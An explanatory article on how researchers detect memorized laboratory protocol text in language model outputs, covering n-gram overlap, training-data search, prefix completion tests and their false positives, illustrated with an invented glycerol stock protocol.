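# Detecting memorized protocol text in language model outputs

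## Protocol text and what it means to memorize it

A laboratory protocol gives written step-by-step instructions for a procedure, including the reagents, amounts, times and temperatures. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write protocols on request. They are trained on very large collections of text from the open web, where protocols are also published, so a correct answer has two possible explanations. The model may have put the steps together from what it learned about biology in general, or it may be reproducing a document from its training data. Researchers call the second case memorization, meaning that the model gives a specific training text a higher probability than comparable text outside its training data.

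Protocols make the two cases unusually hard to separate. Unlike novelists, who almost never write the same paragraph, laboratories will independently write the same instruction, such as "incubate overnight at 37 °C with shaking". A model can therefore produce that line without drawing on any particular document.

### What a protocol contains and where people publish it

In *A guideline for reporting experimental protocols in life sciences*, Giraldo, Garcia and Corcho (2018) reviewed 530 protocols, 455 of them published, and drew up a checklist of 17 elements. Some are bibliographic, such as the title, version number and provenance (whether the protocol adapts an earlier one). Others state the purpose and limitations. Many cover materials: the organism, equipment, consumables, reagents, kits, software and recipes for solutions. The last element is the procedure, a numbered list of steps that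 marks critical steps and pause points and includes timings and troubleshooting advice.

Real protocols often leave some of this out. Giraldo and colleagues cite an instruction to store samples at room temperature until digestion, which gives no temperature in degrees and no duration. If a model rewrites that step and adds "22 °C for 20 minutes", the numbers came from somewhere other than the original step.

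Most protocols are short. *An Annotated Corpus for Machine Reading of Instructions in Wet Lab Protocols* (Kulkarni, Xu and colleagues, 2018) labelled 622 protocols from the repository protocols.io, which averaged 22 sentences, 286 words and 28 separate actions. But length depends heavily on the writer. *BioPlanner* (O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues, 2023) points out that one line or several paragraphs can correctly describe the same technique. Two accounts of one procedure may therefore share very few words.

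BioProCorpus is the largest collection described so far in research on language models and protocols. In *BioProBench*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025) gathered it from six sources as the basis for a set of test questions. They report a total of 26,933 protocols, but their counts for the six sources add up to 26,932.

| Source | Kind of source | Protocols |
|---|---|---|
| protocols.io | Open repository | 9,585 |
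| JOVE | Video journal | 8,947 |
| Bio-protocol | Protocol journal | 4,159 |
| Nature Protocols | Protocol journal | 2,829 |
| Protocol Exchange | Open repository | 1,242 |
| Morimoto Lab | One laboratory's collection | 170 |

protocols.io and JOVE supply more than two thirds of the total. The first of these has grown quickly: its founders counted about 800 public protocols in 2016, and O'Donoghue and colleagues found over 9,000 in 2023. Few developers of leading models publish their training data, so an outsider usually has to infer whether a given protocol was in it. The name for that situation, test material or its source turning up in the training data, is contamination.

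### Why protocol text repeats itself

Protocols use a small vocabulary. Kulkarni and colleagues marked 17,485 action words in their 622 protocols. "Add" accounts for 1,404 of these and "Incubate" for 638. Together with "Remove", "Mix", "Centrifuge", "Transfer", "Wash" and "Place", they make up at least 22% of the action words.

The numbers in protocols also repeat, for physical reasons. *E. coli* grows well at 37 °C, so labs usually grow it at that temperature. Common laboratory freezers run at −80 °C. Small tubes hold 1.5 or 2 mL, so the volumes that go into them fall within a narrow range.

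Researchers also copy protocol text. The best measurements of this copying come from the methods sections of journal articles, which closely resemble protocols. Sun, Errami and colleagues (2010), in *Systematic Characterizations of Text Similarity in Full Text Biomedical Publications*, compared the text of 72,011 biomedical papers. They counted two passages as similar when their similarity score was at least half of what a passage scores against itself. Similar paragraphs were 3.6 times as common in methods sections as in introductions, and 5.8 times as common as in results. Of 935 similar pairs in the methods, 330 (35%) had no author in common, so these were not cases of researchers reusing their own prose.

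Most text reuse happens a sentence at a time. White, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2022) examined the statistical methods sections of 111,731 *PLOS ONE* papers in *An observational analysis of the trope*. Only 0.47% of the papers had copied the whole section from another paper, but 33% contained at least one sentence that matched another paper exactly. One stock sentence about statistical significance appeared, nearly word for word, in 11%. The rates for bench work, such as pipetting steps, could be higher or lower than those for statistics, but I would still expect whole documents to be identical rarely and single sentences often.

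Authors also reword text they reuse. Anson and Moskovitz (2020), in *Text recycling in STEM*, compared 400 papers from 80 research grants, five per grant, and found 1,359 sentences that a team had probably recycled from its own earlier work. About a fifth of the papers had none. In most of the recycled sentences the authors had changed something, sometimes only "asked" to "instructed". In one false alarm, the software matched two sentences about buying chemicals from Sigma-Aldrich and making stock solutions, although the chemicals and solvents differed. Anson and Moskovitz attributed the match to wording that everyone in the field uses. A test for memorization can also mistake such standard wording for memorized text.

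Protocol wording also commonly comes from manufacturers. The US Office of Research Integrity notes that authors adopt language from the operating instructions of their equipment, and that many technical phrases have no acceptable equivalent. Authors probably take wording from kit manuals too, since thousands of laboratories buy the same kit and follow the same leaflet. *Text-Based Plagiarism in Scientific Publishing* quotes Catriona Fennell of the publisher Elsevier as saying there are "only so many different ways you can describe how to run a gel".

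Repositories add copies of whole documents. Teytelman, Stoliartchouk and colleagues (2016), in *Protocols.io*, explain that authors on their platform cannot edit or remove a published protocol, only add a new version beside it. Anyone else can "fork" a public protocol by copying it, changing it and publishing the result. The platform also arranged for another organisation to mirror its public content. One protocol can therefore exist as a dozen near-duplicates that differ only in small details such as formatting or a few words.

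However, Standvoss, Kazezian and colleagues (2024) found in *Shortcut citations in the methods section* that more than 90% of over 750 papers at least once cited an earlier source instead of describing a method in full. The fine details of a method may therefore appear in only one or two documents, even when hundreds of papers use it.

Boilerplate steps appear in nearly the same words in many unrelated protocols, so any competent model can easily produce them, whether or not its training data contained the protocol in question. Near-duplicates of a protocol repeatedly expose the model to one specific text. They also make it hard to be sure that the protocol was absent from training, because forks may remain in the data after the original page is removed.

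### A ten-step example

Suppose a laboratory has posted the following protocol for making a glycerol stock, a frozen sample of bacteria kept for regrowing a strain later. The glycerol protects the cells from ice damage. The protocol is invented for this example. Six of its ten steps are boilerplate, and the other four include choices specific to this laboratory.

| Step | Instruction | Kind |
|---|---|---|
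| 1 | Pick a single *E. coli* colony from a fresh agar plate with a sterile tip. | Boilerplate |
| 2 | Inoculate 5 mL of LB medium containing 100 µg/mL ampicillin. | Boilerplate |
| 3 | Incubate overnight at 37 °C with shaking. | Boilerplate |
| 4 | Dilute 150 µL of the culture into 6 mL of fresh medium and grow for a further 2 h 20 min. | Specific |
| 5 | Chill the culture on ice for 12 min, swirling once after 6 min. | Specific |
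| 6 | Mix 500 µL of culture with 500 µL of sterile 50% glycerol in a cryovial, for a final concentration of 25%. | Boilerplate |
| 7 | Invert the vial several times to mix. | Boilerplate |
| 8 | Stand the vial on a cold aluminium block at 4 °C for 35 min. | Specific |
| 9 | Store at −80 °C. | Boilerplate |
| 10 | After 9 days, streak one vial per batch onto a plate and discard the batch if fewer than 40 colonies grow. | Specific |

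The specific steps are useful for testing because nothing in the biology of *E. coli* would lead someone to choose 9 days rather than 7, or 35 minutes rather than 30. They don't make the science better, and another laboratory could skip the aluminium block and still get good stocks.

### Four origins of a matching text

If a model is asked for a glycerol stock protocol and writes text that matches this one, the match could have happened in four ways.

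**Recall of one document.** The model tells the user to check a vial after 9 days and discard the batch if there are fewer than 40 colonies. Either number alone could be a coincidence, but finding both in the right step suggests that the model is recalling this laboratory's page or a near-duplicate of it.

Knowledge of the technique is enough to explain step 3. Thousands of documents contain some version of it, so a model trained without this laboratory's page would still write it. A good way to distinguish such knowledge from memorization is to ask whether the output would change if the source protocol and all its near-duplicates were removed from the training data.

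A model can sometimes complete a protocol from its context without having memorized it. In step 6, mixing equal volumes of culture and 50% glycerol gives 25% glycerol, so a model that receives the first part of the step can finish it by arithmetic. Similarly, if a materials list at the top of the prompt mentions an aluminium block, a model could guess that the block will appear in step 8. Predictability is how well a competent model can guess a text it hasn't seen, using the context and general knowledge of the technique.

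A model can output protocol text it hasn't memorized by copying it from the prompt or from a web search. In an extreme case from *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) told OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat passages supplied in its prompt, 3,000 from its training data and 3,000 from outside it. The model reproduced both sets at the same rate, so reproducing a passage was not evidence that the model had memorized it. A model with a search tool can similarly copy text from a web page published after it was trained.

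Copying can be hard to spot in a protocol benchmark. Liu and colleagues describe their protocol-writing task as assembling steps already present in the context, but the sample question they print contains no such steps. The test questions came from BioProCorpus. When a system was allowed to search that corpus before answering, the share of reference steps it recovered rose from 42.8% to 62.24%. Some of that gain may come from better use of background knowledge, and some may come from the search returning the protocol that the question was made from.

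A single answer can mix all four origins. In the glycerol example, a model could match six steps out of ten through general knowledge alone, and an evaluator who looked only at the total might mistake the 60% match for copying. Asking where each step, or even each number, came from makes more sense than asking about the protocol as a whole.

### Why the origin matters for dangerous capabilities

AI developers and government institutes run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could substantially help someone cause serious harm. Biology is one of the main concerns. An evaluator can measure protocol planning with harmless procedures like the one above, on the assumption that the skill carries over to other laboratory work.

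Memorized text can inflate a model's score on published protocols. Suppose a model scores 80% on a set of them, with half of its points coming from documents it memorized. On procedures that nobody has written up, its score could drop to 40%. An evaluator who treats the 80% as a measure of planning ability will overestimate how well the model copes with a new organism, a missing reagent or a step that fails.

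A model that recites a memorized protocol may still be as dangerous as its score suggested, because a person can use correct instructions whether the model recalled them or worked them out. Recalled instructions may even be more reliable, because a laboratory has already tried them. A positive memorization test therefore changes what the score means but does not by itself lower the assessed risk. To lower it, an evaluator would need further evidence, for example that the user could have found the same text just as easily with a search engine, or that the model fails when the task differs from the published version.

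### Tests, probabilities and errors

Researchers have four main ways of looking for memorized text:

- Text overlap compares the model's output with the source protocol and counts shared words or phrases, often as n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens.
- Prefix completion gives the model the start of a protocol and checks whether it produces the true remainder.
- Perplexity-based membership inference uses how unsurprising a text is to the model to decide whether the text was in the training data.
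- Changes of wording or quantities show whether the model still performs well when a protocol no longer matches its published form.

All four depend on how a language model produces text. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; the 100 protocols in the dataset of O'Donoghue and colleagues average 641 tokens each. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of these values:

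P(continuation | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

As a hypothetical example, if a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to every correct token in a 20-token continuation of a protocol, the whole continuation has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Suppose one of those tokens is the "9" in "After 9 days", and a second model that never saw the protocol assigns it only 0.02 but matches the first model on the other 19 tokens. The second model's total is about 0.3%, and that one token accounts for the 45-fold difference. Boilerplate tokens contribute almost nothing to such a gap because both models assign them high probabilities.

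Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so low values mean that the model assigns high probability to the text's tokens. Low perplexity can come from memorization or from predictable wording, and the two are hard to tell apart in protocols.

Any test for memorization can produce false positives and false negatives. A false positive occurs when the test flags a text as memorized even though it was not in the training data (a non-member). Step 3 is prone to this error because almost any model will complete it correctly. A false negative occurs when the test misses a text that the model did memorize, perhaps because the prompt failed to elicit it or the model paraphrased it. Cooper and colleagues stress that failure to extract a text is no evidence that it was absent from the training data.

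An evaluator can estimate the false-positive rate, the share of non-members that a test wrongly flags, by running the test on matched controls, which are known non-members as similar as possible to the text under test. Protocols first published after the model's training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data, are obvious choices, provided they are not forks of older ones. False negatives are harder to count because few people outside the developer know which texts a model memorized.

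In a safety evaluation, a false negative counts recall as planning and makes the model look like a better planner than it is. A false positive is more dangerous because it leads the evaluator to dismiss real planning ability as copying.

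## Measuring overlap between generated and published protocols

Text overlap is the easiest of the four tests to run, because an evaluator needs only the model's output and the source protocol. The result depends heavily on how the evaluator counts overlap, and much of the shared text in protocols is boilerplate.

### Four ways to count shared text

Suppose a model answers a request for a glycerol stock protocol with only the six boilerplate steps of the earlier example (1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9), word for word, and leaves out everything specific to that laboratory. The figures below are illustrative, since a real model would vary the wording more. If "37 °C" counts as two words and "50%" as one, the source protocol has 133 words and the six-step answer has 64.

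N-gram overlap is the share of the source's n-grams that also appear in the output:

overlap = source n-grams that also occur in the output ÷ all source n-grams

With n = 3, the source has 113 three-word runs, or trigrams, counted only within steps. The boilerplate steps contain 52 of them, so the overlap is 46%. Some evaluators instead divide by the number of trigrams in the output, which gives the same answer a score of 100%.

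The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run of text that appears in both documents. Here it is 32 words long and consists of steps 1 to 3. Three consecutive steps in identical words would be better evidence of copying than any one of them alone, but this run contains no choice specific to the laboratory.

Two other measures come from machine translation and summarization. As *Clinical Trials Protocol Authoring using LLMs* (2024) explains, BLEU takes the share of the output's n-grams that occur in a reference text, combines the shares for several values of n with a geometric mean, and penalizes outputs shorter than the reference. The usual version goes up to n = 4:

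BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼, where B = e^(1 − r/c) if c < r, and 1 otherwise

Here pₙ is the share of matching n-grams, c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. Nearly all the n-grams in the six-step answer match, so the bracketed part is 0.95. But the answer is less than half as long as the source, so B is only 0.34 and BLEU is about 0.32. Many papers multiply BLEU by 100, which would make this score 32.

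ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A common form of the score is 2L/(c + r), where L is the number of words in that subsequence and c and r are the word counts of the two texts. All 64 words of the answer appear in order in the source, so ROUGE-L is 128/197, or 65%. Because it allows gaps, ROUGE-L stays high when a few words are inserted into a copied sentence, whereas the longest common substring breaks at the first insertion.

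### Removing common phrases

An evaluator can correct for boilerplate by dropping n-grams that also occur in many other protocols. Suppose the evaluator has a collection of 20,000 unrelated protocols and drops every trigram that occurs in at least 1% of them. This would remove both "at 37 °C" and "on ice for", although the second comes from one of the specific steps. If the filter removes 48 of the 52 boilerplate trigrams and 13 of the 61 others, 52 trigrams remain. The six-step answer contains 4 of these, so its overlap falls from 46% to 8%.

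By comparison, an eight-step answer that also reproduces steps 8 and 10 word for word, including the 35 minutes on an aluminium block and the threshold of 40 colonies, has an overlap of 73% before the filter and 60% after it.

Rarity weighting is a softer version of the same idea. The evaluator keeps every n-gram but gives rare ones more weight, often with a formula borrowed from search engines:

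weight = ln(N ÷ d)

N is the number of protocols in the collection and d is the number that contain the n-gram. If each common trigram occurs in 2,000 of the 20,000 protocols and each rare one in 2, their weights are 2.3 and 9.2.

| Illustrative overlap with the source | Six-step answer | Eight-step answer |
|---|---|---|
| All trigrams | 46% | 73% |
| Common trigrams removed | 8% | 60% |
| Trigrams weighted by rarity | 24% | 65% |

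Both corrections need a large reference collection. A random set of 100 protocols has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing a phrase that occurs in 1% of all protocols, and the phrase would then look unique. BioProCorpus is large enough to avoid most such errors. Its developers cut it to 22,413 protocols in July 2026 to keep only openly licensed text, according to the BioProBench project's page.

The evaluator also has to remove the source protocol's forks from the collection. If a dozen remain, a phrase that would otherwise occur in one document occurs in 13, and its weight drops from 9.9 to 7.3. Niche techniques can make weights too high. When only three protocols in the collection use a certain kit, the wording of the kit's leaflet gets almost as much weight as a laboratory's own choices.

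Even with a perfect collection, a rare phrase can be easy to predict, as the final glycerol concentration in step 6 is.

### High overlap as quality and as recall

Developers of protocol benchmarks use the same measures to grade answers. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025), which introduced the SciRecipe dataset, scores generated protocols with BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, a related measure that also gives credit for synonyms. It adds separate measures for the number, order and meaning of the steps. Higher overlap scores count as better answers on the benchmark, so a model that recited the source protocol perfectly would get the top scores, but a contamination audit would treat those scores as a sign of recall.

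O'Donoghue and colleagues distrusted n-gram scores in 2023. They noted that correct protocols differ in their level of detail, and argued that small changes can ruin an experiment and that BLEU may miss the order of actions or the relation between substances. For example, "Add the acid to the water" and "Add the water to the acid" contain the same six words, but the second can make the acid boil and splash.

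They scored pseudocode, a simplified form of computer code, instead of prose. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, defined about ten functions for each of 100 protocols from protocols.io and rewrote the steps as calls to those functions. Step 3 of the glycerol protocol might become `incubate(culture, "37 °C", "overnight", shaking=True)`. A laboratory scientist checked the results line by line and left 59 of the 100 unchanged. The model under test then received a title, a description and the list of functions, and had to write the pseudocode.

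With this method, O'Donoghue and colleagues could score the choice of steps separately from their order. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose the functions about equally well: 92% to 93% of their calls were correct, and they found 90% to 91% of the calls in the reference. To score order, the researchers counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's sequence of functions into the correct one, and divided by the length of the correct sequence. GPT-4 did better on this measure, with 0.40 edits per function compared with 0.50 for GPT-3.5.

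BioPlanner used BLEU to score the values inside each pseudocode function call, such as temperatures and volumes. GPT-4 scored only 0.12 on BLEU but 83% on a measure of similarity in meaning. The two scales are not directly comparable, and values such as "37 °C" are probably too short for BLEU to work well. The prompt also revealed part of the answer because it usually listed the functions in roughly the order of use, and shuffling them lowered the scores.

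None of these scores shows whether GPT-4 had memorized the protocols. O'Donoghue and colleagues also asked a GPT-4 agent to write a protocol for growing *E. coli* and storing it in glycerol, using functions retrieved from other protocols in their dataset. They followed it in the laboratory, and the cells survived storage at −80 °C. However, making glycerol stocks is so routine that this success does not indicate where the instructions came from.

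BioProBench's generation task relies more heavily on overlap. Liu and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-R1 write the tasks from published protocols, instructing it to extract the content from the original text and not invent it. Among the models they tested in 2025, the highest BLEU score was 10.23 out of 100 and the highest ROUGE-L was 20.70, which they took as a sign of "limited lexical overlap and fluency". Their count of recovered steps is more lenient because it accepts any step with a sufficiently similar meaning.

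An average BLEU score of 10 doesn't rule out memorization of the protocols. The average can include a few protocols that a model recited in full, and a model can also recall a document's quantities while putting the steps in its own words.

Overlap is weaker evidence of either planning or memory when the prompt contains the source text, because the model can copy it. It is unclear whether BioProBench's prompts contain the source steps, but the low scores suggest that the models either did not have them or rewrote them heavily. On the BioPro Project leaderboard, the team's own agent, apparently the one that searches BioProCorpus, scores 16.37 BLEU on this task, while models without search score 7.11 to 10.27. Some of the agent's extra overlap may be with text it retrieved.

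*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) has 149 tasks in which a model must extend or modify one of 96 published protocols, and the prompt deliberately includes that protocol. A good answer should keep much of the original, so overlap with it is close to meaningless. The benchmark instead uses a second language model to grade each answer against a list of criteria.

Checklists reduce the dependence on exact wording, but they can still reward recall. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026) uses a checklist drawn from the source and gives up to 30 of 100 points for fidelity to the source's operations and key conditions. A model could earn those points just as easily by reciting the source as by working out the same conditions.

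To use overlap as evidence of recall, an evaluator should therefore first remove every n-gram that also occurs in the prompt or in retrieved documents. In step 8, the aluminium block would then not count if the materials list mentioned it, but the 35 minutes still would.

### Searching the training data

A match between an output and a source protocol does not prove that the source was in the training data. For a few models, outsiders can check whether it was. The Allen Institute for AI has published the training data of its OLMo 2 models, and a search index called infini-gram can count how often any phrase occurs in it.

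Such an index lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that starts there, so all copies of a phrase sit next to each other. The program finds the first and last copy by repeatedly halving the list. Even with a trillion tokens, each search takes only about 40 halvings.

Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, used infini-gram to search the OLMo 2 data for mathematics problems. The stock phrase "Express your answer as a common fraction" occurred 6,519 times. To find individual problems, Anand searched for a run of words from the middle of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used test set. Of the 346 problems long enough for a 15-word run, 183 (53%) had a match. Of the 219 long enough for a 25-word run, which is very unlikely to match by chance, 77 (35%) had a match.

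Anand also searched DCLM-baseline, a public collection of web text, and found only 8.1% of the 15-word runs and 6.8% of the 25-word runs. Most of the matches were in mathematics data, so searching only general web text would have missed them. The same could happen with protocols if a developer adds a special collection of scientific text to its training data.

For the glycerol protocol, a search for "Incubate overnight at 37 °C with shaking" would find many copies and reveal nothing about this laboratory's page. A search for "discard the batch if fewer than 40 colonies grow" would be much more informative. However, exact searches can miss copies that are written slightly differently. Some documents have "35 minutes" where others have "35 min", a hyphen may replace the minus sign in −80 °C, and the "µ" in "µL" can be either of two characters that look the same. An evaluator should search for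 several variants before concluding that a protocol is absent.

A match in the training data is evidence of contamination, but it doesn't prove memorization. A model may have processed a page once during training and be unable to reproduce any of it.

Outsiders cannot run this search on closed models such as GPT or Claude. They can search public web collections instead, but failing to find a protocol there is only weak evidence that it was absent from the training data. Open training data can also be hard to search. Olmo 3's data is public, but it had no index when Anand studied the model, so Anand searched its predecessor's data instead.

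### Testing developers' matching rules on boilerplate

Developers who search their training data for test questions need a rule for what counts as a match. According to *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI looked for shared runs of 50 characters when it checked GPT-4, and Meta looked for runs of eight tokens when it checked Llama 3.

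Developers also differ in how they handle matches. Anand notes that Olmo 3's developers removed text that matched benchmarks from the data for later stages of training, but not from the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage. A claim that a developer has "decontaminated" a model may therefore cover only part of its training.

The table uses the glycerol protocol to show how three such rules would handle laboratory text. Each rule is applied to single steps, compared with the original protocol. The 25-word rule uses the longer of Anand's two search lengths. In the last row, a model has rewritten step 10 as "On day 9, streak a vial from each batch on a plate; throw the batch away if you count under 40 colonies."

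| Text compared with the source | 8 tokens | 50 characters | 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3, word for word (boilerplate) | Match | No match | No match |
| Step 2, word for word (boilerplate) | Match | Match | No match |
| Step 10, word for word (specific) | Match | Match | No match |
| Step 10, reworded with the same numbers | No match | No match | No match |

None of the rules separates the specific step from the boilerplate. Step 3 has seven words, but most models would split it into about ten tokens, enough to meet the eight-token rule. If one shared run counts as a match, almost every protocol will match something in the training data, including new ones. The 50-character rule doesn't flag step 3, which has 40 characters, but it flags step 2, which has 59 and is just as ordinary. The 25-word rule flags neither step, but it also misses an exact copy of step 10, which has 21 words.

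A developer could require a larger share of the text to match before calling a protocol contaminated. This would help only if the threshold were high, because boilerplate steps make up 48% of the words in the glycerol protocol.

All three rules miss reworded text, which is common. Anson and Moskovitz found that authors had changed something in most of the sentences they recycled. The rewritten step 10 still has both of the laboratory's unusual numbers, 9 days and 40 colonies, in the right place. For protocols, searching for rare combinations of values would probably catch more copying than searching for long runs of words.

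Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also concluded that no single n-gram length works well, partly because models they retrained without the matching text could still complete some of it.

### Splitting data by source protocol

Researchers face the same problem when they try to separate test protocols from the material a system learns from. In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a system that repairs faulty protocols and turns them into instructions for laboratory robots and people. To test the repairs, they took protocols from SciRecipe and introduced one error into each, for example by changing an incubation temperature from 37 °C to 4 °C. They used 400 of the altered protocols to build a memory of troubleshooting advice and kept 2,000 for testing. They kept all altered versions of the same source protocol on the same side of the split.

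With the memory, the system identified the type of error in 77.6% of the test protocols, up from 66.9% without it. Because of the split, it cannot have learned the corrections from other altered versions of the same source protocols. But different source protocols share text, and an entry about restoring 37 °C in one *E. coli* protocol could help with any other protocol that contains the same step. Such knowledge is useful in a laboratory, so the gain may be genuine, but it doesn't show that the system can handle unfamiliar procedures.

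A fork with its own identifier could also end up on the opposite side of the split from its original. The experts who selected the source protocols may have left out such copies, but Li and colleagues describe checking protocol identifiers, not shared wording.

Li and colleagues' second test set provides better evidence. It contains 259 protocols with naturally occurring errors, written by teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. Li and colleagues kept these protocols out of the memory, and the system's accuracy still rose from 54.4% to 76.8%. The advice therefore carried over to documents from a different source, although student teams use many of the same standard steps.

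The split also doesn't affect the original training of the underlying language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The training data may have included any of the source protocols, which could raise the scores both with and without the memory.

Researchers could make such splits stricter by first grouping protocols that share many rare n-grams, so that forks stay on the same side as their originals. Removing boilerplate from one side would mean removing most of the protocols, since nearly every procedure that uses *E. coli* involves growing it at 37 °C.

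## Prefix completion and the length of the missing text

Text overlap depends on what the model happens to write when someone asks for a protocol. Prefix completion is more direct because the model has to finish a particular document. Outsiders can run the test without access to the training data, and it has become a common way to check benchmarks for contamination. However, a model can also correctly finish a text it has not memorized if very little is missing or if the opening already determines the ending, and both are likely in protocols.

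### How the test works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the document, usually after a fixed percentage of its words. The first part is the prefix and the rest is the remainder.
2. Feed the prefix to the model as plain text, without the formatting that marks a message in a chat.
3. Decode greedily, which means taking the most probable token at every position.
4. Compare the continuation with the true remainder.

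Exact match is the strictest score and requires the model's continuation to begin with all of the missing text. ROUGE-L is more lenient, and some evaluators flag an item as memorized when its score reaches 0.75.

Greedy decoding gives the same continuation every time, which makes the test easy to repeat, but it can miss memorized text. Suppose a model, in step 10 of the glycerol protocol, gives "throw" a probability of 50% and the correct word, "discard", 45%. The greedy continuation contains "throw" and fails the exact match, even if the model would have got every other word right.

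Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) described an early prefix-completion test for chat models in *Time Travel in LLMs*. Their "guided" prompt named the dataset, gave the opening of an item and asked for the exact ending. A second prompt left out the name. If naming the dataset brought the completions significantly closer to the originals, they concluded that the model had been trained on the dataset. They also tried a simpler rule, which counted a dataset as contaminated if GPT-4 found one exact match or two near-exact matches among ten items.

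The simpler rule agreed with human experts in 27 of 28 cases across two models and 14 parts of seven datasets. But the experts applied the same rule, so the agreement shows that GPT-4 can recognize a match and doesn't establish that a match proves training. Golchin and Surdeanu had better evidence from a second experiment. They trained GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets that it had previously failed to reproduce, and it then exactly completed at least one item from each.

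A guided prompt for a protocol would name the repository and the title. The rule of two near-exact matches in ten would be far too loose, because steps like "Store at −80 °C" could produce both matches for almost any collection.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used plain-text completion to test whether Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models had memorized mathematics test problems. They suspected this because other researchers had raised the models' mathematics scores by training them with random rewards, which should teach a model nothing about mathematics. The same training did little for Meta's Llama. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems exactly, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly without the end of the question. Neither model completed any problems from a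 newly released set.

When Wu and colleagues wrapped the same 60% prefixes in Qwen's official chat format, the share of correct answers fell from 53.6% to 20.2%. Developers of closed models often offer only a chat interface, where the model may also refuse. In a completion test in *KMMMU* (2026), a set of Korean exam questions, GPT-5-Mini refused at least 94% of the time, so its near-zero scores are weak evidence of what it memorized.

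### Short remainders and false alarms

When given a long prefix, a model may complete a text exactly without having memorized it. When Wu and colleagues included the first 80% of each problem in the prompt, both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama completed 5% of the new problems exactly, although they were unlikely to have memorized them.

In November 2026, Anand measured how often this happens in seven open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters: two Qwen2.5 models, two Qwen3 models, two distilled models from DeepSeek, and Olmo 3. Anand cut the 500 MATH-500 problems after 40%, 60% or 80% of their words, and flagged a problem when the model's continuation scored at least 0.75 on ROUGE-L. The table gives the results for four of the models at a 60% prefix.

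| Share of MATH-500 problems flagged, by words left | 8 or fewer | 9–14 | 15–24 | 25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.5% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 17.4% | 8.0% | 2.9% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15.7% | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 11.8% | 9.3% | 3.8% | 0% |

All seven models showed the same decline. Depending on the model, 49% to 73% of the flags came from problems with at most 8 words left. Such problems make up 36% of MATH-500 at a 60% prefix and 73% at an 80% prefix. Anand also ran the test on MinervaMath, an older benchmark whose remainders are about twice as long, and it flagged only 0.4% to 3.3% of the problems.

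Short remainders could simply be easier to memorize. To check, Anand used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, as true negatives, meaning items a correct test should not flag. The 2026 problems came out after all seven models. Three of the models could have been trained on the 2025 problems, so Anand also reported the 2026 results separately.

With 40% and 60% prefixes, exact match flagged none of the 420 model-problem pairs. With 80% prefixes, it flagged 8.6%, or 6.2% when Anand counted only the 2026 problems. ROUGE-L did worse, flagging 2.1% at 60% and 13.1% at 80%. AIME problems typically end with a short request such as "Find m+n", and an 80% prefix often leaves out only that request.

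Without these controls, an evaluator could mistake Olmo 3's MATH-500 score for mild contamination. At an 80% prefix, the model exactly completed 11.0% of MATH-500 and 11.7% of the AIME problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the figures were 25.4% and 13.3%, so about half of its MATH-500 matches could be false positives. Wu and colleagues' finding is much more reliable because they used exact match with a 60% prefix, and Anand found no false positives in that setting.

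### Endings that the opening gives away

The false alarms could be due to shared style, because many mathematics problems end with the same stock phrases. Anand tested this by comparing each flagged continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length, and kept a flag only if the continuation matched its own problem's ending better than it matched 99% of the others. This removed 21% of the 384 flags, whereas Anand had predicted at least 30% in a plan registered before the experiment.

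Anand concludes that most flags on short remainders come from problems whose opening determines the ending. For example, a problem that starts "Let N be the number of ways to seat six people" will probably end with "Find N". A model can supply that ending without having seen the problem, even if no other problem ends the same way.

Olmo 3's results fit this explanation. If the model were recalling problems, the test should flag a larger share of those that appear in public training data. It flagged 1 of the 28 problems (4%) that Anand found in a public web collection, and 16 of the 163 (10%) that appeared neither there nor in the training data of Olmo's predecessor. This is only weak evidence against recall, because the first group is small and neither dataset is Olmo 3's own training data.

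Anand tested only mathematics, so applying the results to protocols is inference. Shared endings are probably more common in protocols, where many steps are boilerplate. If an evaluator cuts the text partway through a single step, shared wording could easily explain more than 21% of the flags. If the evaluator cuts whole protocols 60% of the way through, the remainders will be long, and few protocols will share one.

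Protocols also contain many endings that follow from earlier steps. Li and colleagues planted errors in protocols, in some cases by changing the text so that it prepared *N* samples but later used reagents for *M*. In others, they deleted a step that a later one depends on, such as stopping a labelling reaction before washing the cells. These changes count as errors because the rest of the protocol determines what belongs there, and a model can use the rest of the protocol in the same way to fill in missing text. If a protocol calls for 50 µL of buffer in each of 24 tubes, a model can work out that the total is 1.2 mL.

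O'Donoghue and colleagues measured something similar with their pseudocode. Given a partly finished protocol, GPT-4 chose the correct next function 70.6% of the time, or 57.0% when they shuffled the list of functions. Its values for temperatures, volumes and other quantities matched less closely, with a BLEU of about 0.35. Memory could have contributed to these results, and BLEU is a poor measure for such short values, but the next operation still seems considerably easier to guess than the exact amounts.

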